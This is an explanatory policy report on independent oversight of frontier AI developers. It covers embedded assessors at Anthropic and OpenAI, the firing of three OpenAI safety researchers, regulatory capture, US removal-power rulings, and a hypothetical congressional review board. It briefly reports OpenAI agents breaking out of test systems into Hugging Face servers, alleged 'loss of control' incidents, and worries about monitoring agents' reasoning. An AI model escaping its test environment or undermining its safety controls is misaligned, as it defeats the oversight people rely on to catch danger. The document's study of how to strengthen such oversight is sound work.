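Anthropic has so far withheld the same evidence from elected politicians. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic says it is concerned that the material would help other developers. That is a good reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from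 a committee that promises secrecy.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will check how good OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

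The terms vary a good deal. The table compares METR's at Anthropic with those that Apollo and Transluce have at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see | Models, code, data and training records relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
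| What the company keeps back | Customer data, legally privileged papers, model architecture | Items it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI approves a request |
| What they may publish | Findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with confidential details redacted | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
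| What they can stop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI may also ask for time before an assessor publishes. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its work as essential. The right is useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight.

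In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who come in. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test systems in the summer of 2026 were running in internal training and evaluations, so Transluce might be unable to publish what it learned about a similar case.

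But Transluce will give all its findings, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints there directly. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. If the committee is willing to act, warning it privately may do more good than publishing a report without the main evidence.

Goodfire is less independent. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a contractor than an inspector. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz also observes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

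Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

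OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The limits would still probably have mattered in the spring, when OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand the strange traffic from its agents. An outsider could have followed up a clue such as a puzzled message between colleagues, but the documents OpenAI selected would not have included it.

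Around the time of the announcement, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to demand internal records through the court, which none of the assessors can do.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, about six weeks before announcing the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the summer's breakout, in which the agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's report in late August had revealed the scale of the incident.

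OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

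The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it did so verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real cause was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking anything. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

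Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has published no evidence of the breach and the researchers infer the company's motives from the timing. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did later sign an agreement with METR, but a narrower one than METR had proposed. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

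The dismissals probably made embedded evaluation harder, whichever account is true. If OpenAI is right, three people who knew the rules broke them, but their colleagues still don't know exactly what they did. Employees who want to help an assessor but aren't sure what they are allowed to say have a strong reason to say less. OpenAI could make them less afraid to talk by publishing a clear description of what staff may tell assessors without asking first.

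### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks get rotating teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice, while six people at a frontier developer would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (*Global Security Mag's Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

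Rosenbacke and colleagues see a deeper difference in the examiners' position. The state or an industry levy funds bank supervisors, so no bank can cut off their money after a dispute. Supervisors can also go beyond questions and warnings, and their strongest sanctions include freezing a product, blocking a dividend and withdrawing a licence. An evaluator with a desk at an AI company and the right to publish has none of these powers.

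METR's need for access to AI companies is a bigger problem for its independence than money is. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR lives on donations and takes no fee from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. A bank is legally required to let its examiners in, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. METR therefore has some reason to avoid a quarrel that might end its access. Its willingness to say that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold suggests that this hasn't silenced it so far.

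Publishing a report can also be a kind of sanction. METR's report led a parliamentary committee to write to Anthropic within about three weeks. But the committee, too, can only ask questions, and nobody with the power to halt Anthropic's research has acted on the findings.

Supervision can begin without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues think supervision of AI companies could also begin this way, with a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions. An expelled bank lost a service it needed, and AI developers would have to recreate that pressure.

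The failure of Credit Suisse suggests that access and legal powers are not enough on their own. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action. It did not use its strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence, which might have caused the panic it wanted to prevent because the bank was so large. FINMA could not impose fines, and it asked for that power after the failure. An overseer that could only warn an AI company or shut down its main product might hesitate in the same way.

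## How can an outside body be kept independent and get an answer?

METR's need for access shows that a body can refuse AI companies' money and still depend on them. Anyone setting up an outside body therefore has to ask separately who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who might hire them later, who funds the body, who supplies its information, who sets its agenda and who controls publication. Even a body that can speak freely is easy to ignore unless it has some way to make the decision-maker answer it.

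### How overseers are captured

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In the best-known account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new rivals. Firms lobby for these because each gains enough to make the effort worthwhile, while each customer loses too little to fight back. Politicians supply the rules in return for votes and money. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from road competition.

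Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, answered in 1976 that politicians rarely give an industry everything it wants, because consumers vote too. Congress gave the critics more evidence when it ended most controls on air fares in 1978 and loosened those on road haulage in 1980, although much of each industry had fought to keep them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, editors of a 2014 collection of research on capture, complained that scholars often infer capture from any rule an industry likes, even though a rule can suit both the industry and the public. They wanted evidence that the industry had acted to turn the regulator away from the public interest, and they thought capture was usually partial. If so, a government can limit capture without abolishing the regulator.

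AI developers probably influence their overseers more through knowledge than through money. An overseer that learns from developers which tests are normal and which worries are naive may come to share their outlook, even if no one offers it a favour.

Advisers can be captured too. By Stigler's reasoning, a company should spend less on winning over a body whose advice it can reject. But a favourable opinion from respected outsiders helps a company with customers and politicians, and it may be easy to get, since advisers often have few staff and no duty to consult the public before they speak. When advice has legal consequences, as the vaccine committee's does, an industry has as much to gain from capturing the advisers as from capturing a regulator.

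### Appointment, money and information

The quickest way to appoint advisers is to let the official or company seeking advice choose them. It will probably listen to people it chose, but it may choose people who already agree with it. Alternatively, an outside institution could draw up a shortlist, or political opponents could each fill some of the seats. Sharing the seats fits the theory that a decision-maker learns more from advisers who lean in opposite directions. Members can also choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This keeps outsiders from packing the body, but over the years the body may fill with people who think alike. Choosing members by lottery is hard to rig, but it suits only lay seats.

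Anyone who can cut the body's budget has power over it, including a legislature. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, with a permanent expert staff, from 1972 until it ended the office's funding in 1995. Astrachan and colleagues treat this as a warning, because the office lost its funding even though it had a basis in statute and a good reputation. Donors can also lose interest. A levy on the whole industry is probably the safest source of funding if the law fixes it for several years, because neither a single company nor a budget committee can then cut the money because of an unwelcome report.

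Rosenbacke and colleagues propose funding their independent body through a levy. No contributor would pay more than 20% of the total, and two years' funding would be in place before the body judged anyone. The cap means the body needs at least five contributors, which may be hard to arrange among frontier developers alone. The plan also collects from pension funds and other large investors.

An overseer can take the information a company selects, draw its own sample or have open access to the records. Letting the company select takes little work and protects its secrets. Open access gives the best chance of finding a rare fault, but it takes more work and increases the risk of leaks. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend recording and publishing every limit on access, whichever method is used. This takes little effort and makes it possible to see when access is gradually narrowing.

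### Agenda, publication and later employment

Advisers can be free to answer as they see fit but have no say over the questions, as on the Food and Drug Administration's committees. The sponsor should be able to ask questions, since advice is most useful when a decision is pending. But members also need the right to add subjects, and the support of a third of them should be enough. If it took a majority, a pro-industry majority could keep awkward subjects off the agenda.

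Rules on publishing an outside body's findings can range from a company veto, through redaction, to complete freedom. Developers have real secrets, and some details of a dangerous ability would help attackers. A sensible compromise is to let the company read a draft, correct mistakes and request redactions, while someone else settles any dispute. Under the plan by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the organisation sees the judgement first, and the body prints the organisation's response unedited alongside it, which gives the organisation a fair hearing without control of the text.

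Members who hope to work for a developer have a reason to be gentle with it. A ban on such jobs for a year or two after members leave reduces the temptation, but it discourages good candidates from joining, because so much AI expertise is in private companies. Paying former members for part of the waiting period would help. The ban would not prevent bias from friendships and habits of thought, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that people able to do this work "have often worked for a laboratory, or will".

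### Dismissal and the Supreme Court

Even a body with good arrangements on all these points can be timid if someone can dismiss its members at will. The usual protection is a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct. American law has ruled out this protection for most regulators since June 2026.

*Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and by law the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution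 gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officers who use it.

The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed such protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling strictly covers only the FTC. But dozens of other agencies have similar provisions, which are now legally vulnerable.

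Roberts denied that the old arrangement had taken agencies out of politics, and argued that officials whom the President could not dismiss had become more subservient to Congress. The history of the 1935 case gives this view some support. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of that case, as a former congressman with close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated. Protection from dismissal also protects officials who are already too close to an industry.

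The ruling's effect on an AI body depends on what counts as executive power. The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of that power, but said that an agency exercises it when the agency "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies all count, so Congress probably cannot protect the head of an AI licensing agency from removal.

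Congress can still create independent agencies to help with its own work. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may help Congress to legislate. A panel that studied AI models and reported to Congress would therefore have a good chance of keeping members who are protected from removal. A panel with power to investigate is a harder case, because elsewhere in the opinion Roberts calls investigative power "quintessentially executive". The difference is probably one of purpose, since the FTC investigates companies to enforce the law against them. The Court did not say whether a panel could keep that protection if it made developers hand over records but used them only to inform Congress.

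Members of the National Transportation Safety Board have had the same kind of statutory protection from dismissal as FTC commissioners. The board's accident reports and recommendations look informative, but it also rules on pilots' appeals over their licences, and the Court treats deciding cases inside an agency as executive. If that reasoning applies, one modest binding power could expose the members of a mainly advisory body to dismissal at will. It would be safer for Congress to put the advisers and the binding authority in separate bodies.

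In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day by five votes to four, the Supreme Court upheld the rule that the President may remove governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, only "for cause". Governors serve 14-year terms. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Court held that the limit on removal is constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows the first two national banks, which early Congresses had placed beyond presidential control. It also found that Trump had failed to give Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for doing so. It did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissal, so Cook stays in office while the case continues.

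Roberts's reasoning in the Cook case explains well why the power to dismiss matters even when nobody is dismissed. If any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, that threat would weigh on governors as they decided what to say and how to vote. The same is true of an AI regulator, but the Federal Reserve's exception is unlikely to cover one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. It suggests that the Court might look for a founding-era precedent before allowing another, and AI regulation has no obvious one. Congress could not simply give the job to the Federal Reserve either, because the Court said in a footnote that its approval of the exception might not extend to new powers remote from monetary policy.

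The Congressional Research Service mentions other tools that Congress still has, such as Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a voting rule that requires support from the minority party. Under a four-vote rule, for example, a commission divided three to two would need at least one minority vote to act. However, these rules can only prevent a commission from acting, so they would restrain a president who wanted to use an AI regulator against political enemies but not one who wanted it to ignore a dangerous model.

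### Protection in Europe

European legislatures face no such obstacle. EU law requires national data-protection authorities to act with complete independence and forbids their members to take instructions. It gives the authorities their own budgets and allows governments to dismiss members only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. In 2014, under an earlier version of the law, the EU's top court ruled against Hungary for ending its data-protection commissioner's term early. Protection for AI regulators is weaker. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission and follows its leadership.

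In Britain, Parliament can protect a regulator's members however it likes, and can later change those protections. The law governing the embryology authority lets a minister remove a member on listed grounds, such as long absence or unfitness. But ministers who cannot easily dismiss a member can still apply pressure. In January 2025 the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority stepped down after ministers pressed regulators to do more for economic growth. His interim replacement had once run Amazon's British business.

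### Making a decision-maker answer

An adviser without a veto can still make its advice awkward to refuse. The best-tested way is to require officials to respond, as the Secretary of Transportation must when the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation. An official who must sign a refusal and give reasons creates a document that a court, a journalist or a later inquiry may read. Astrachan and colleagues think this is part of the reason the Government Accountability Office has so much influence.

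To be useful, a duty to reply should name the official who must answer and require a separate response to each recommendation. The reply must be due before the decision takes effect. Ninety days may be reasonable for railway equipment, but an AI model could have millions of users by then. The official should also report later on whether the promised changes happened, which the National Science Foundation did not have to do for its visiting committees. An official can still meet these requirements with bland wording, particularly if the advice is as general as the NASA safety panel's was, so advisers have to make recommendations specific enough to be clearly accepted or refused.

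A right to publish works similarly when nobody is obliged to reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that says publicly whether a proposed law is sound. The government can go against the council's advice, but it has to do so publicly.

An outside body also needs the right to start its own inquiries, because officials are least likely to ask about problems they would rather leave alone, and it needs guaranteed access to records. If a legislature will grant only one of these powers, it should probably be access, because advisers who learn nothing new have little to publish and nothing to demand an answer to.

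A trigger goes further by passing a case to a regulator, as the EU Scientific Panel's qualified alert does. A low threshold could swamp the regulator with doubtful cases, while a high one could keep well-founded concerns from reaching it. The regulator should have to give reasons for closing a case, which the EU's AI Office does not have to do.

Governments can add financial pressure without a licensing law, through the grant conditions and purchasing rules that Astrachan and colleagues favour. An agency could, for instance, refuse to buy models from a developer that had not answered the panel. This would matter most to companies that sell a lot to the government.

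### Three designs

A company that does not want to wait for legislation can set up its own ethics board. An internal board can easily learn what the company is doing, but managers can dismiss its members or abolish it. An external board is more independent but relies on the company for information. If the company breaks a contract to obey the board, a court will usually order it to pay compensation, not to comply. Rights attached to a special class of shares, as at Anthropic, are easier to enforce. The company can also fund the board several years in advance and forbid the removal of members over the substance of their decisions. But the company chooses how much of this protection to grant, so these arrangements work best where managers already want to be restrained.

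Astrachan and colleagues judged their four models of a public body for criminal justice on six criteria: ease of creation, expertise, openness, stability, influence and speed of response. No model did well on all six. A congressional committee can create a subcommittee by a simple majority vote, but the next Congress can abolish it just as easily. The National Commission on Forensic Science included people from many fields and met in public, but it lasted only four years. The sentencing commissions came closest to a good balance, though they need legislation and steady funding.

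The most useful part of the design is its two layers. Representative members make the judgements, and a permanent technical staff does the testing and retains knowledge from earlier work. The evidence that such a body would have influence is weaker. One of the most successful examples, an FBI advisory board on police information systems, reportedly had over 96% of its recommendations adopted. But its members work closely with the agencies that use the systems, so the figure may mean only that both sides usually wanted the same thing. The comparison also appeared in March 2026, three months before the Supreme Court cast doubt on protected terms of office for any new body with power over companies.

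Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body that would ask companies who can stop a dangerous system, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI develops faster than anyone can check it. The body would not test models. A satisfactory answer would need a named person, a date, a number, and a stopping power that someone had used or tested, or an admission that nobody had. The body would have five to seven members, including one each from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No developer being judged could have a seat. Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove them.

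This body would have one AI specialist among at least five members, so it would be poorly equipped to judge a cyberattack test. The mix is reasonable for its own task, because a lawyer or an investor can tell whether a company has named someone with the power to stop a release. But a company could give a perfect answer and still have a dangerous model. The body's role is also somewhat unclear, because the term sheet says it is not a regulator, while the main text would give it sole power to extend an emergency stop imposed by a separate supervisor. Three of the proposal's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they would benefit if the idea spread.

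| | Company ethics board | Hybrid favoured by Astrachan and colleagues | Body proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whatever the company assigns | AI in criminal justice | Who can stop an AI system |
| Membership | The company chooses at least the first members | Mixed members with a permanent technical staff | Five to seven people from different fields |
| Money | The company, perhaps years ahead | Public funds | A levy, with no payer above 20% |
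| Source of influence | Contract, shares or reputation | Required replies, grants and purchasing rules | Published judgements |
| Main weakness | The company sets the limits | It needs lasting political support | Companies may refuse to take part |

### An illustration: reviewing a frontier release

This illustration, with invented numbers, shows how these choices might fit together in the United States. Congress creates an 11-member AI Review Board that works for Congress and has no power over companies. Four members are AI specialists, three are lay members, and four are experts in biology, computer security, accident investigation and law.

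The leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate each choose one specialist and one other expert from a shortlist drawn up by the National Academies. A lottery among volunteers with no ties to the industry fills the lay seats. The experts serve a single six-year term. The lay members serve a single two-year term, which is short enough to keep them from becoming insiders. Members may not own shares in AI companies, and they may not work for a developer for two years after leaving. Congress may remove them only for misconduct, after they have had a chance to reply.

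A permanent staff of 30 does the testing. The board costs $20 million a year, twice the budget of the government's existing testing centre, and frontier developers fund it through a levy. No company may pay more than a fifth, or $4 million. Six developers could cover the full cost within that limit, but if mergers left only four, the levy would raise at most $16 million and Congress would have to provide the rest.

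The law requires developers to submit every covered model 45 days before release. The board has 30 of those days, and the Secretary of Commerce has the remaining 15. The Secretary's only binding decisions are whether to delay or restrict a release and whether to fine a company that withholds records. The board's vote does not itself stop a release, because the 45-day wait applies to every covered model.

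The board votes separately on technical matters and on whether a risk is acceptable. The four specialists and one other expert who knows the subject decide technical matters, with three of the five votes needed. Lay members do not vote on these, but the specialists must answer lay members' written questions before voting. All 11 members then vote on whether the risk is acceptable, and six votes are enough to send the case to the Secretary with a recommendation.

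Suppose a developer submits a model and reports that it is poor at attacking industrial control systems. The developer gave the model an hour for each of 20 simulated attacks, and one succeeded. The board's staff give it ten hours and better tools, and seven succeed. The developer objects that ordinary criminals do not have those tools. A lay member asks how long water companies would need to fix the weaknesses, and the computer-security expert estimates 60 days. The technical group decides by 4 votes to 1 that the developer's test understated the danger.

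The full board then votes 7–4 to refer the case. It recommends letting the company release the model on time but without the ability to run unattended for the first 60 days. The four dissenters argue that a foreign model can already do much the same. On day 30 the board publishes its findings, the dissent and the company's reply, leaving out the details of the attacks. By day 45 the Secretary must accept all, part or none of the recommendation and give reasons. If the Secretary imposes the restriction, the company can challenge it in court, where the board's published reasoning will probably be the main evidence.

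This process could fail before it begins if the developer describes the model as a minor update and never submits it. The board could open its own inquiry, but only once it had noticed. The developer might also use the model internally for months before releasing it. A review tied to release would miss an incident like the breakout at OpenAI, so the law would also need to cover the most capable models while companies are using them internally.

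Testing could go wrong too. If developers submitted 24 models a year, the staff would have about two reviews open on average, but companies often release rival models within days of each other. Five reviews at once would leave six staff for each. The specialists might also share a mistaken assumption about how attackers work, and the 4–1 vote and the lay members' questions might not expose it.

The Secretary is the weakest point because the President can dismiss the Secretary at any time, and a president who wanted the release could make that known. A refusal with reasons would at least be public, and Congress could question the Secretary about it. But if the Secretary did not answer, the developer could release the model on day 45. Congress could prevent this by making referred models wait for a reply. The board's vote would then delay a private company's product, which a court might well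 regard as an exercise of executive power.

The board's access to records carries a similar legal risk. In the illustration, the statute creates the duty to hand them over and the Secretary enforces it, so a Secretary who disliked the board could leave it without evidence. If the board enforced the duty itself, a court might decide that its members were exercising executive power and could not be protected from dismissal. In past cases the Supreme Court has usually struck down the protection and left the rest of the agency in place. The President could then replace the members of a board that still had access to every developer's secrets. Congress could guard against this by providing that, if a court finds the board cannot have both the power to compel records and protection for its members, the board loses the power and its members keep the protection.
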